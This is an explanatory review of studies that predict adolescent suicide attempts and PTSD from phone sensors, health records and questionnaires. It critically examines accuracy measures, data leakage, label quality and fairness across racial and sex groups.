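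No independent group appears to have repeated the homestay finding in adolescents. In *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published from 2015 to 2025 that used phones or wearable devices to study suicide-related outcomes, and found 14, of which 3 included adolescents. Only two used location data: the study by Auerbach and colleagues and one of adults. Neither combined location with health records to make predictions.

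The review reports that both location studies found a significant association, but it counted a study as positive if any one measure was related to any one outcome. The adolescent study met this generous standard even though entropy and distance predicted nothing.

Kirshenbaum, Pagliaccio and colleagues (2026) later studied sleep in the same adolescents in *Smartphone-Measured Sleep Health Risk Factors Detect Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adolescents*. They estimated time in bed from the longest period each day when the phone did not move. They had usable data from 145 participants, 11 of whom had a total of 18 suicidal events, including 3 actual attempts. When time in bed was one standard deviation above a participant's own average, the odds of an event in the following week were 1.85 times as high (95% interval, 1.01 to 3.28).

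This result was the reverse of the researchers' hypothesis that shorter time in bed would precede events. The association was stronger on weekdays, which they suggest could reflect missed school or more time at home. Staying home in bed would increase both homestay and time in bed, so the two studies may have measured the same behavior. The studies cannot confirm each other because they share participants and probably many events. Kirshenbaum and colleagues report associations but no test of accuracy on held-out weeks.

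Typed language may provide more direct information. *In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) examines messages, searches and notes from five adolescents in the same project who were hospitalized for a suicidal crisis. In four of the five, suicide-related language and negative sentiment increased during the ten days before admission. Both also rose at other times, and the software could not reliably tell a joke from a serious statement. The researchers chose these participants because they had been hospitalized, so the study cannot show how often the same language would cause a false alarm in other teenagers. Keyboard data were available on 96% of days in the month before admission, compared with 78% for location and 33% for surveys.

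*Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health* (Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues, 2026) combined location with many other measurements, but it detected suicidal thoughts that pupils had already reported. The study recruited 103 pupils with a mean age of 16.1 from three London schools. They first completed a questionnaire with a question about thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks, and then used an app for 14 days. Each day they could rate experiences such as loneliness and negative thinking, while the app collected data from the sensors they had allowed.

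| Data given to the model | Balanced accuracy for suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|
| Phone sensors | 0.62 |
| Pupils' daily ratings | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.77 |

Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The ratings predicted better than the sensor data, but adding the sensor data improved the predictions. These results come from the 67 pupils who supplied both ratings and sensor data. The other 36 had not enabled any sensors, and only 36 of the 103 pupils were still sending sensor data on day 14.

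When Kadirvelu and colleagues tested the combined model on 45 pupils from five other schools, balanced accuracy fell to 0.63. They call this external validation, but they had added another 45 pupils from the same group of schools to the training data. The fall might have been larger in schools with no pupils in the training data.

The phone's average latitude was among the sensor measures most strongly correlated with suicidal thoughts. Latitude may indicate which school or neighborhood a pupil belongs to, while living farther north in London is unlikely to cause suicidal thoughts. A model that relies on latitude could therefore fail if used in another city.

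Other projects have not yet answered the question. *Real-Time Real-World Digital Monitoring of Adolescent Suicide Risk During the Six Months* (Barzilay, Fine and colleagues, 2023) is a plan to monitor adolescents after they leave an emergency department. *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents* followed 99 high-risk adolescents aged 11 to 18 for six months to examine whether monitoring was feasible, not whether it could predict suicidal events.

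More data do not always improve prediction. Kim and colleagues' review included a study of 102 young adults aged 18 to 25 recruited in an emergency department. Sensor data on heart rate, steps and sleep predicted next-day suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.56. Participants' answers to repeated questions sent to their phones predicted them with an AUC of 0.84, which remained 0.84 when the sensor data were added.

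### A higher AUC in adults

The other location study in the review reports better accuracy, but in much older patients. In *One-Week Suicide Risk Prediction Using Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring*, Barrigon, Romero-Medrano and colleagues (2023) followed 225 psychiatric outpatients in Madrid who had a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior and a mean age of 43. Over six months, 18 attempted suicide and 14 came to the emergency department for psychiatric care.

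The researchers looked for any abrupt change in a patient's routine, rather than just more time at home. They divided each day into 48 half-hour periods and recorded distance travelled, presence at home, steps and app use in each. A model then sorted each patient's days into as many as ten types, such as active or inactive days. The system raised an alert when the mix of types had probably changed during the previous week. For suicidal events within one week, the AUC was 0.78, but the paper gives no confidence interval. Only 52% of patients were still uploading data after six months.

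No threshold could avoid both missed events and false alarms at the accuracy and event rate that Barrigon and colleagues report, although they argue that a suitable one would. The 32 events over an average of 140 days of monitoring give a weekly risk of about 0.7%, the same as among the American adolescents. A model with an AUC of 0.78 can typically reach a sensitivity and a specificity of about 71% at the same threshold. With that weekly risk, about 1.7% of its weekly alerts would come before an event.

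The method might also work less well in teenagers. Their routines change abruptly at the start and end of every school term, so a change that may be a warning sign in an adult with a steady job may only mean that a 15-year-old's summer holidays have started.

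## Judging predictions of posttraumatic stress

Researchers have built far fewer models of PTSD in adolescents than of suicide attempts. The PTSD models rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires from the first weeks after a traumatic event. No published model appears to predict adolescent PTSD from long-term health records or phone location. One location study followed adult women, most of whom already had PTSD, though a later review presents it as evidence about children.

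### Predicting PTSD in injured children

Saxe, Ma and colleagues (2017) made the first attempt to predict childhood PTSD with machine learning, in *Machine learning methods to predict child posttraumatic stress*. They used data on 163 children aged 7 to 18 who were hospitalized with an injury. Within hours or days of admission, researchers had collected 105 measures of each child, covering the injury, pain, stress hormones, several genes, past losses and symptoms, and the parents' own distress. Three months after discharge, they measured the children's symptoms with a standard scale, the UCLA PTSD Reaction Index. A score of 38 or more counted as PTSD, although it indicates a high level of symptoms rather than a clinical diagnosis. Only 11 children (7%) reached that score.

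| Method | AUC, all 105 measures | AUC, selected measures |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Stepwise logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Lasso | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Ordinary logistic regression using all 105 measures did no better than guessing, which is unsurprising with only 11 cases. The best result came from a support vector machine, a method that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups.

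Saxe and colleagues tested their models carefully. They used nested cross-validation, choosing each model's settings using only the training children and then measuring accuracy on children who played no part in that choice. They also repeated the analysis 400 times with the outcomes randomly shuffled. A fair procedure should then give an average AUC of 0.5, and theirs did. For the support vector machine with all measures, 95% of the shuffled results fell between 0.32 and 0.71. An AUC of 0.79 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, though an AUC of 0.7 could be.

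The model's accuracy is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives the AUC of 0.79 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.95. A model with an AUC of 0.79 typically has a threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are both about 72%. So even if 0.79 is right, the model would flag about 8 of the 11 children with PTSD and 43 of the other 152 at that threshold, and about one alert in six would be correct. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the high symptom cutoff, the restriction to injured children and the short follow-up of three months.

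### Why the selected measures may not be causes

Saxe and colleagues selected measures with an algorithm called HITON-PC, which keeps a measure only if its link to the outcome remains after accounting for other measures. The outcome came three months after the measures, so it could not have caused them. Saxe and colleagues therefore interpret the selected measures as direct causes of PTSD.

This reasoning works only if the data include every important common cause and enough cases to test the links reliably. With 11 cases, the selection was unstable. When the team repeated it on 100 random resamples, the procedure selected 58 different measures at least once, but only 10 more than 20 times. Those ten included earlier PTSD, pain and the parents' acute stress, all plausible risk factors. They also included breastfeeding and attending religious services, both linked to lower risk, and the anesthetic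 ketamine, linked to higher risk.

Children who need ketamine may have had more painful injuries or procedures. Saxe and colleagues accept that ketamine use could be a proxy for something they did not measure, though they also consider it possible that ketamine causes PTSD. This result does not justify changing how hospitals use ketamine. The selected measures could still help predict PTSD even if they do not cause it.

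### What emergency department data leave out

Only one of the ten most stable predictors, the ketamine dose, came from the child's medical record. Eight came from questionnaires or interviews and one from a saliva sample. The model therefore does not show what a hospital could predict from its existing data.

The study closest to a record-based model for adolescents is *The Relationship Between Demographic and Medical Characteristics and the Development of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Children*. Research nurses took information from the emergency department notes of 231 patients aged 8 to 17 in the East of England, and a research assistant interviewed the children two months later. Ten percent had PTSD. Pulse, blood pressure, head injuries and the number of injuries differed between children with and without PTSD. In logistic regression, children who came in after an assault had about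 five times the odds of PTSD (95% interval, 1.51 to 17.00).

*Predictive models of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Memarzia, Lofthouse and colleagues, 2024) appears to cover the same group of patients, 17% of whom had come in after an assault. If the odds ratio of five is right, roughly a quarter of the assaulted children and 7% of the others developed PTSD. Following up every assaulted child would then reach a little under half of the children who develop PTSD.

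Memarzia and colleagues compared four sets of predictors, using ordinary regression to predict PTSD symptoms nine weeks after the event.

| Predictors | Variation in PTSD symptoms explained |
|---|---|
| Number of injuries, head injury, pain, opiate pain relief, hospital admission | 3% |
| Sex, assault, earlier traumas, social support and other background facts | 5% |
| Fear, panic and feelings of unreality during the event | 33% |
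| Thoughts and memories about the event two weeks later | 55% |

Hospital records contain most of the facts in the first row but little of the information in the last two. The strongest predictor in the last row was a child's negative beliefs about the event and its consequences. A model that used only emergency department data would therefore miss most of what a clinician could learn by asking.

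The 55% is probably higher than it would be in new patients, because Memarzia and colleagues measured it on the same children they used to fit the regression. The predictors and the outcome also both came from questionnaires the children answered, and some of their answers at two weeks may already have reflected PTSD symptoms. Answers to the same questions explained 56% of the variation in symptoms of depression and of generalized anxiety, so the questions may identify distressed children in general.

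Judging these predictions depends heavily on how PTSD is defined. A structured interview using American criteria identified PTSD in 10% of the children, while Memarzia and colleagues' questionnaire, based on international criteria, identified it in 23.5% of a nearly equal number of children. A clinic would need to check which definition each model used before comparing their positive predictive values.

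### Later studies of children

In *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives of children and adolescents?*, Giuliani, Sharp and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could estimate symptoms from how children describe a traumatic event. They had transcripts from 400 patients aged 6 to 17 in the United Kingdom and South Africa, recorded two to six weeks after the event. Symptoms were measured at about the same time, so the software was detecting current symptoms rather than predicting later ones.

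Two language models, RoBERTa and XLNet, predicted symptoms less accurately than a rule that gives every child the average symptom score. Both date from 2019 and are much smaller than current language models, so the result does not show that a newer model would fail. Asking children simple questions about how vivid and disorganized their memories were worked better. Their answers explained 58% of the variation in symptoms in the UK sample but only 11% in South Africa. It is unclear whether the children, the translation or the symptom scales account for the difference.

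*Predicting mental health trajectories after potentially traumatic events* (Tutus, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of a different outcome. It used data on 4,141 American children who were about 9 or 10 at the start and had experienced at least one potentially traumatic event. The models predicted whether a child's emotional or behavioral problems would stay low or become persistent over three years. The best AUC was 0.715 for emotional problems and 0.828 for behavioral problems.

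Neither outcome is PTSD, and the children may have had these problems for reasons unrelated to the event. Tutus and colleagues also excluded children with mild problems (1,373 from the emotional analysis and 2,040 from the behavioral one). These children are the hardest to classify, and a clinic could not exclude them because it would not know in advance who they were. The AUC would probably be lower if the models had to score every child.

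Several of these models have not been compared with a simple baseline of trauma severity, current symptoms, earlier mental health problems and key social circumstances, a comparison that a clinic would need. *Genetic and Social Determinants of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, a review, recommends testing complex models this way. Saxe and colleagues compared several methods, but their simple models used either all 105 measures or those an algorithm had selected. Their results do not show whether a few questions chosen by a clinician would have done as well.

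### Why record-based models of PTSD can look too accurate

Record-based models of PTSD have been designed for populations other than adolescents. Papini, Iturralde and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model using electronic health records*, predicted trauma- and stress-related disorders in the year after a hospital stay for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested their model on 128,783 hospital stays from later years. *Identifying individuals with undiagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder* describes a model for finding missed cases among 2.1 million US patients, which had an AUC of 0.75.

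Anyone who builds such a model for adolescents has to decide where the label comes from. Crow, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Misleading Results in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Predictive Models*, measured how much this choice matters in 1,343 US veterans with an average age of 41. They used almost the same predictors to predict PTSD diagnoses from health records and from structured interviews. The AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for the record diagnosis but 0.71 to 0.76 for the interview diagnosis.

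The PTSD status in the record differed from that in the interview for 27% of the veterans. About a quarter of those with PTSD according to the interview had no PTSD diagnosis in their record. Timing may explain part of this difference, because the record diagnosis could date from any point in the period studied, while the interview covered only the time since the previous round of the study.

The higher AUC for the record diagnosis seems to come partly from how often veterans used health care. Most of the predictors were counts of visits and prescriptions. Veterans who use more care have more entries in their records and more chances to receive a PTSD code, so a model can predict the code partly from the amount of care. On average, veterans with a PTSD code had entries in 35% of the record columns, compared with 11% for those without one. The difference was smaller when Crow and colleagues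 grouped the veterans by interview diagnosis (31% compared with 14%).

The effect may be larger or smaller in adolescents, but the cause would be the same. A teenager with PTSD who rarely sees a doctor probably has no diagnosis on record. A test against the same diagnosis codes would count a low score for that teenager as correct, as it would for a teenager whose suicide attempt was never coded.

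### A location study of adult women

Reviewers cite Lekkas and Jacobson (2021), *Using artificial intelligence and longitudinal location data*, as the location study for young people. It covers 185 German women who had experienced sexual or physical abuse before the age of 18. At the time of the study, 150 had PTSD (mean age 35.5) and 35 had no mental disorder (mean age 32.1). A phone app had recorded each woman's location for seven days. The model detects existing PTSD rather than predicting who will develop it, and no adolescents took part.

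The data came from *Life within a limited radius* (Friedmann, Santangelo and colleagues, 2020). For each day, the researchers had calculated how many minutes a woman spent more than 500 meters from home and her greatest distance from home. Lekkas and Jacobson expected these two measures to reflect the avoidance typical of PTSD.

Lekkas and Jacobson report an accuracy of 80.6% and write that phone monitoring could correctly diagnose PTSD about 81% of the time. But 150 of the 185 women had PTSD, so labelling every woman as having it would be right 81.1% of the time. Wshah, Skalka and Price (2019) warn in *Predicting Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Risk*, a study of symptom surveys in 90 adults, that accuracy can mislead in this way when one group is much larger than the other.

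The accuracy figure alone is therefore not evidence that the model works. The other results do show some signal, because they give more weight to the small group. The counts in the next table are calculated from the published percentages, and those in the middle row are approximate.

| Method | Right among 150 with PTSD | Right among 35 without | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
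| Label every woman as having PTSD | 150 | 0 | 81.1% | 50% |
| Model, threshold used for reported accuracy | about 128 | about 21 | 80.6% | about 73% |
| Model, balanced threshold | 120 | 26 | 78.9% | 77.1% |

Compared with always guessing PTSD, the model at the balanced threshold misses 30 women with PTSD but correctly identifies 26 of the 35 women without it.

The paper gives a sensitivity of 74.3% and a specificity of 80%, but the two figures are probably swapped. No whole number out of the 150 women with PTSD gives 74.3%, but 26 out of the 35 women without PTSD does. The model therefore probably identified 80% of the women with PTSD.

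The AUC of 0.816 does not depend on the size of the groups either. If the test was fair, an AUC this high is very unlikely to be due to luck.

A clinic would still learn little from a negative result. At the balanced threshold, 30 of the 56 women the model labels as not having PTSD do have it. The positive predictive value is high, at 93%, mainly because PTSD was so common in the study. Friedmann and colleagues cite research in which about 35% of people abused as children develop PTSD. At that base rate, the positive predictive value would be about 63%.

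Lekkas and Jacobson also compare their model with psychiatrists. They use kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 between the model and the diagnoses, higher than between clinicians diagnosing depression (0.28) or generalized anxiety (0.20) in an earlier trial. Neither of the clinicians' figures is for PTSD, which trained interviewers can diagnose much more consistently, with a kappa of 0.82 in Crow and colleagues' study.

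### How the stacked model may have inflated its results

Lekkas and Jacobson used stacking, in which a final model takes the predictions of other models as input. They processed the location data in three ways and fitted five types of model to each version.

| Version of the data | What the five models received |
|---|---|
| Daily predictions | 15 summaries, such as the average and the spread, of each woman's daily PTSD probabilities from an earlier model |
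| Daily values | 14 numbers, for time away and distance on each of seven days |
| Weekly summaries | 39 numbers, such as averages, variability and differences between weekdays and weekends |

This gave each woman 15 predicted probabilities of PTSD. The final model, which used gradient boosting, combined them into a single score.

At every stage, Lekkas and Jacobson used out-of-fold predictions, so each woman's prediction came from a model trained on other women's data. This precaution is not enough when another model learns from those predictions. Suppose Anna is in the test group for the final model. Her own 15 probabilities came from models that had not used her data. But the final model learned from the other women's probabilities, and most of those came from models that had used Anna's data, including her diagnosis. Her diagnosis therefore influenced the final model before it was tested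 on her.

In an extreme case, this can make a useless model look perfectly accurate. Suppose location is unrelated to PTSD, and an early model predicts the share of women with PTSD in its training data. If the researchers leave out one woman with PTSD, 149 of the remaining 184 have it, so her prediction is 81.0%. If they leave out a woman without PTSD, the share is 150 of 184, so her prediction is 81.5%. A final model could learn that the higher number means no PTSD. It would then classify all 185 women correctly but be unable to predict PTSD in anyone new.

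Lekkas and Jacobson rebalanced the groups during training by creating artificial examples of women without PTSD, which should remove most of this clue, but subtler ones could remain. To rule them out, researchers have to set aside the test women before fitting anything, including the early models, and use their data only to score the final model. Lekkas and Jacobson describe nested testing only for the model that made the daily predictions.

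They also seem to have chosen the final model's settings with the same cross-validation that produced the reported results, which would make those results slightly too good. How much the two problems raised the AUC is unknown, but they could get a good indication by shuffling the women's diagnoses and rerunning the entire procedure, as Saxe and colleagues did. An average AUC clearly above 0.5 would reveal leakage.

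The paper calls its approach "externally validated", but all the women came from the same study. Nobody has reported testing the model on women from another place.

### What the location model may be detecting

Friedmann and colleagues' original analysis is another reason for caution. The maximum distance from home did not differ significantly between abused women with and without PTSD (p = 0.604), either overall or on weekends. Time away from home did not differ significantly either (p = 0.449). The researchers found a difference in time only after they adjusted for employment, living situation and hometown size. In that adjusted analysis, the women with PTSD spent more time away from home.

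A machine-learning model could still find a real signal, for example if women with PTSD have more irregular weeks but the same averages. But that signal may have little to do with avoidance, because among the women with PTSD, those who reported avoiding reminders more strongly did not spend noticeably less time away from home or stay closer to it.

The model may detect depression or anxiety rather than PTSD. Of the women with PTSD, 67% also had a mood disorder and 60% an anxiety disorder. They came from a PTSD treatment trial whose participants had to have emotional instability and at least two other features of borderline personality disorder. The comparison women had never had a major psychiatric disorder, received psychotherapy or taken psychiatric drugs, so almost any sign of poor mental health would help to tell the groups apart.

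Lekkas and Jacobson acknowledge that they could not separate PTSD from related disorders. Doing so would require a comparison group of abused women who have depression or anxiety but not PTSD. A clinic needs this comparison because the patients it finds difficult to diagnose usually have some disorder, and it has to determine which one.

Hometown size could also affect the predictions. The average hometown had about 1.0 million inhabitants for the women with PTSD and 1.7 million for the abused women without it. People in smaller towns may travel farther to work or shops, so a model could classify women as having PTSD because of differences between their towns.

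### How a review turned the women into children

Three years later, White, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Health Innovations for Screening and Mitigating Mental Health Impacts of Adverse Childhood Experiences*, presented this study as promising evidence that artificial intelligence could "identify and treat children with PTSD", although the study included no children and treated nobody. They also repeated that the method diagnosed PTSD more than 80% of the time, without mentioning that 81% of the women in the study had it.

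The original title may have contributed to the mistake. The women had been abused in childhood, but they were adults already diagnosed with PTSD when the tracking began. A quick reader could take the title's phrase "persons who develop posttraumatic stress disorder following childhood trauma" to mean children whom researchers followed until some developed PTSD.

The study did not meet the review's criteria. White and colleagues set out to include only research conducted in the United States on child and adolescent mental health, but these data came from adults in Germany.

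## Checking whether the model works equally well for different groups

A model's overall AUC mostly reflects its largest groups. White patients made 84.5% of the visits in Josselyn and colleagues' study and Black patients 3.7%, so the overall AUC could change little even if a model missed nearly every Black patient who attempted suicide. A clinic therefore needs separate results for each group it treats. It also has to decide which performance measures matter most to equalize across groups, because a model usually can't equalize all of them when attempts are more common in one group than in another.

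### Where unequal performance comes from

Health records contain less information about people who get less care. A teenager whose family can't reach a psychiatrist may be as depressed as a classmate who sees one, but have no diagnosis, prescription or visit on record. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, describes this problem in asthma models. The models' balanced error rate, which averages the errors for children with and without the outcome, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for those better off. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others.

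The labels can also be less accurate for one group. If hospital codes miss more suicide attempts by boys than by girls, as Edgcomb and colleagues' chart reviews suggest, a model trained on them will underestimate boys' risk, and testing it against the same codes can hide the error.

A pattern that holds only in a small group also has little influence on the model, because the fitting procedure minimizes the total error over all patients. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* covers US veterans, 92% of them men. Its model built from administrative data had an AUC of 0.57 for men and, for women, 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Adding social and behavioral information raised both figures by about 0.03, so the gap remained almost as wide.

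### Four kinds of equality

| Kind of equality | What is the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Equal AUC | The chance that a patient who attempts suicide scores higher than one who does not |
| Equal sensitivity | The share of patients with an attempt whom the model flags |
| Equal positive predictive value | The share of flagged patients who attempt suicide |
| Calibration by group | The observed rate among patients with the same predicted risk, which matches the prediction |

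An example shows how they conflict. Suppose the base rates are 0.55% for Black adolescents and 0.37% for White adolescents, as in Tsui and colleagues' questionnaire study. A model gives every patient a predicted risk of either 0.25% or 3.25%, each prediction exactly matches the actual rate in both groups, and the clinic flags everyone at 3.25%. The predicted risks are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
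|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Patients with an attempt | 550 | 370 |
| Patients flagged | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct alerts | 325 | 130 |
| Missed patients | 225 | 240 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| Sensitivity | 59% | 35% |
| Specificity | 90% | 96% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and an alert means the same thing in both groups. But it finds 59% of the patients who attempt suicide in group A and only 35% in group B, where more of the attempts come from patients who look low-risk.

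To raise the sensitivity in group B to 59%, the clinic would also have to flag about 35,000 of the patients with a predicted risk of 0.25%. This would find 89 more patients who attempt suicide, but it would lower the positive predictive value in group B from 3.25% to about 0.6%.

Starting from equal sensitivity leads to the same conflict. If the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% in both groups, its positive predictive value would be 3.2% in group A and 2.2% in group B. This follows from the odds formula for positive predictive value:

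$$\frac{\text{PPV}_A/(1-\text{PPV}_A)}{\text{PPV}_B/(1-\text{PPV}_B)} = \frac{\pi_A/(1-\pi_A)}{\pi_B/(1-\pi_B)}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the base rates. The sensitivity and specificity cancel out because they are the same in both groups. Unless the model makes no false alerts at all, a difference in base rates then guarantees a difference in positive predictive value.

Calibration by group is a sensible first requirement because it lets a clinic respond the same way to patients with the same risk, but it isn't enough alone. A model that gave every patient their group's average risk, such as 0.55% in group A and 0.37% in group B, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell patients within a group apart. The clinic also needs to know the AUC in each group and how many patients in each group the model misses at the chosen threshold. If more attempts go unrecorded in one group, good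 calibration shows only that the predictions match the recorded attempts.

### The warning from models of suicide deaths

The best-known evidence of unequal performance comes from *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models* (2021), by Coley, Johnson and colleagues. They studied nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients aged 13 and over, with a mean age of 42. They trained a lasso logistic regression and a random forest on half of the patients to predict death by suicide within 90 days of a visit, then tested both models on the other half. The AUCs below also appear in Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

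| Recorded race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide, both halves | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

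The differences in sensitivity were larger. The 10% of visits that the logistic regression scored highest included 62% of the White patients' visits that preceded a suicide, 28% of those by patients with no recorded race, and 10% of those by Black patients. For the random forest, the figures were 53%, 29% and 7%. Using the top 5% of visits, one of the models identified nearly half of the suicides among White patients but about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021).

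The figures for Black patients come from very few deaths. The two halves of the data together had 65 visits by Black patients who later died, so the test half probably had about 30, and a sensitivity of 10% means the model flagged about 3 of them. People who died had made an average of four visits in the preceding 90 days, so the 30 visits may represent only seven or eight people. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is very uncertain.

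In the logistic regression, the AUC for Black patients was only about 0.05 below that for White patients, so poor ranking within the group probably explains only part of the gap in sensitivity. Another likely cause is Black patients' low recorded suicide rate, about a fifth of the rate for White patients. Race was one of the candidate predictors, so the model could give Black patients lower scores overall, and few would then pass a threshold shared by all groups. Group B in the example has low sensitivity for a similar reason.

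A lower score may still be wrong. Coley and colleagues suggest that officials may misclassify some suicides in these groups as accidents. The recorded rate would then be too low, and the model would have learned to predict that lower rate. They also cite barriers to mental health care and clinicians who are less likely to diagnose or treat these patients. They could not determine which explanation is right.

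Patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate of any group, so a low base rate cannot explain the results for them. Their records may contain less information. In Psychiatric News, the psychiatrist Walter Wilson asks whether these patients distrust the health system or visit too rarely for staff to record their race.

### Evidence that models of attempts do better

These findings apply to models of suicide deaths, but the models Kaiser Permanente was using in its clinics at the time predicted attempts or self-harm. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute reports that an audit of the attempt model used in Washington found no racial or ethnic disparities. *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity* (Papini, Hsin and colleagues, 2023) tested another attempt model, which performed well across racial and ethnic groups, according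 to Healio (2023).

Shortreed and colleagues' simple logistic regression for predicting suicide attempts within 90 days of a specialist visit had AUCs from 0.83 to 0.86 across racial and ethnic groups, though most of the patients were adults. Attempts are much more common than deaths, so there were more examples to train the model on in every group. For deaths, the researchers had too few cases to calculate confidence intervals for Black, American Indian, Alaska Native or Pacific Islander patients.

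A model that predicts suicide attempts equally well across groups may not predict suicide deaths equally well. In the same data, the recorded attempt rate after specialist visits was 0.52% for Black patients and 0.71% for White patients. The recorded death rates were proportionally much further apart, at 0.002% and 0.027%.

Models can work for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, despite the low AUCs for these groups. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested existing models on 331,588 visits by adults to an Indian Health Service facility in the southwestern United States. Of these patients, 94% were American Indian or Alaska Native. For attempts within 90 days, Simon and colleagues' primary care model had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for a model from Vanderbilt University and 0.66 for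 the facility's existing screening.

Despite its higher AUC, that model was not better at every threshold. At the threshold where it found 35% of the visits that preceded an attempt, staff would have had to evaluate 50 flagged visits to find one of them. Screening required 39 at about the same sensitivity, although the confidence intervals overlap. The model's advantage is that a clinic can lower the threshold to find more patients, which it cannot do with a fixed yes-or-no screen.

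A model's positive predictive value can also differ between groups even when its developers consider its performance equal. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* tested a model on the live records of 77,973 patients at Vanderbilt. Among patients with the highest scores, there was one attempt for every 176 Black patients and one for every 373 White patients. A high score was therefore about twice as likely to be followed by an attempt for a Black patient, which suggests that the model may have underestimated Black patients' risk relative to White patients'. But only 85 patients in the whole study attempted suicide, so the difference is uncertain.

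### What studies of adolescents have found

In the largest comparison limited to adolescents, Tsui and colleagues tested their 13-question model separately in Black and White patients aged 12 to 17. For attempts within a year, the AUC was 0.79 (95% confidence interval, 0.76 to 0.83) for Black patients and 0.82 (0.79 to 0.85) for White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The study included 200 attempts by Black patients and 261 by White patients, enough to detect a large gap. However, the confidence interval for the difference includes an AUC as much as 0.06 lower for Black patients.

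The result for boys is less certain. The AUC was 0.79 for girls, who made 433 of the attempts, and 0.75 for boys, who made 116. This difference was not significant either, but the confidence interval includes an AUC up to 0.10 lower for boys. Shortreed and colleagues found a similar gap in their much larger sample of all ages, with AUCs of 0.858 for women and 0.825 for men.

Tsui and colleagues call these results "good fairness" based only on a comparison of AUCs. Their model does not use race or sex, so a boy and a girl with the same answers get the same predicted risk. Girls in the study attempted suicide at nearly four times the boys' rate. Unless differences in their answers account for that whole gap, the model underestimates girls' risk and overestimates boys'. AUCs calculated within each sex cannot reveal these errors.

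The other study of adolescents had the opposite result, but it was much smaller and looked at a different outcome. Choi and Cohen (2025), in *Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health*, used data on 839 young people (mean age 12.4), many of whom had come to the attention of child protection services. They tested whether a score for how often a child had experienced abuse or neglect could identify those with clinically high levels of depression, anxiety, anger, posttraumatic stress or dissociation. The score's AUC was 0.84 for White participants and 0.67 for Black participants.

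This evidence concerns detecting current symptoms, not predicting suicide attempts, and it comes from 11 White and 20 Black participants with high symptom levels. Choi and Cohen treat any comparison with fewer than 20 cases in a group as exploratory. When they used the same score to predict symptoms at age 16, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.65 and did not differ significantly.

The paper recommends giving priority to questions about emotional abuse, partly on the grounds that they are fair to both groups. But the number of types of emotional abuse and the overall frequency score both had AUCs of 0.84 for White participants and 0.67 for Black participants. Judging by the confidence intervals, one gap appears to have been barely statistically significant and the other to have narrowly missed significance, which is a poor reason to call one score fair and the other unfair.

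The opposite mistake is to assume that groups are equal because the difference between them isn't statistically significant. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts sudden deterioration in a pediatric intensive care unit. The model detected 83% of events among White patients and 57% among Black patients, but the paper presents it as fair because the p-value for the difference was 0.07. A 26-percentage-point gap would matter a great deal to patients if it were real, and the study was too small to rule it out.

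### What a dozen attempts can show

Josselyn and colleagues, whose patients were mostly adults, had even fewer cases for their comparison by race. Among Black patients in the test data, one in primary care and 12 in mental health care attempted suicide. In some comparisons, the models flagged none of them.

With one patient, the sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. With 12, each patient changes it by about 8 percentage points. If a model finds 6 of the 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 79%. If it finds none, the true sensitivity could still be as high as 26%. That would show that a model with 90% overall sensitivity does worse for these patients, but not whether it would find a few of them or none.

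A hospital that wants to measure a sensitivity of about 50% to within 10 percentage points needs roughly 96 patients who attempted suicide in each group. At the attempt rate among Black adolescents in Tsui and colleagues' study, it would have to follow about 17,500 of them for a year to reach that number. Most hospitals would have to pool data with others.

Josselyn and colleagues also calculated the ratio between the shares of patients flagged in different groups. They applied the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests unfairness. Most of the models fell below this threshold for race, ethnicity and sex. Performance was lower for Hispanic patients on every measure, especially sensitivity.

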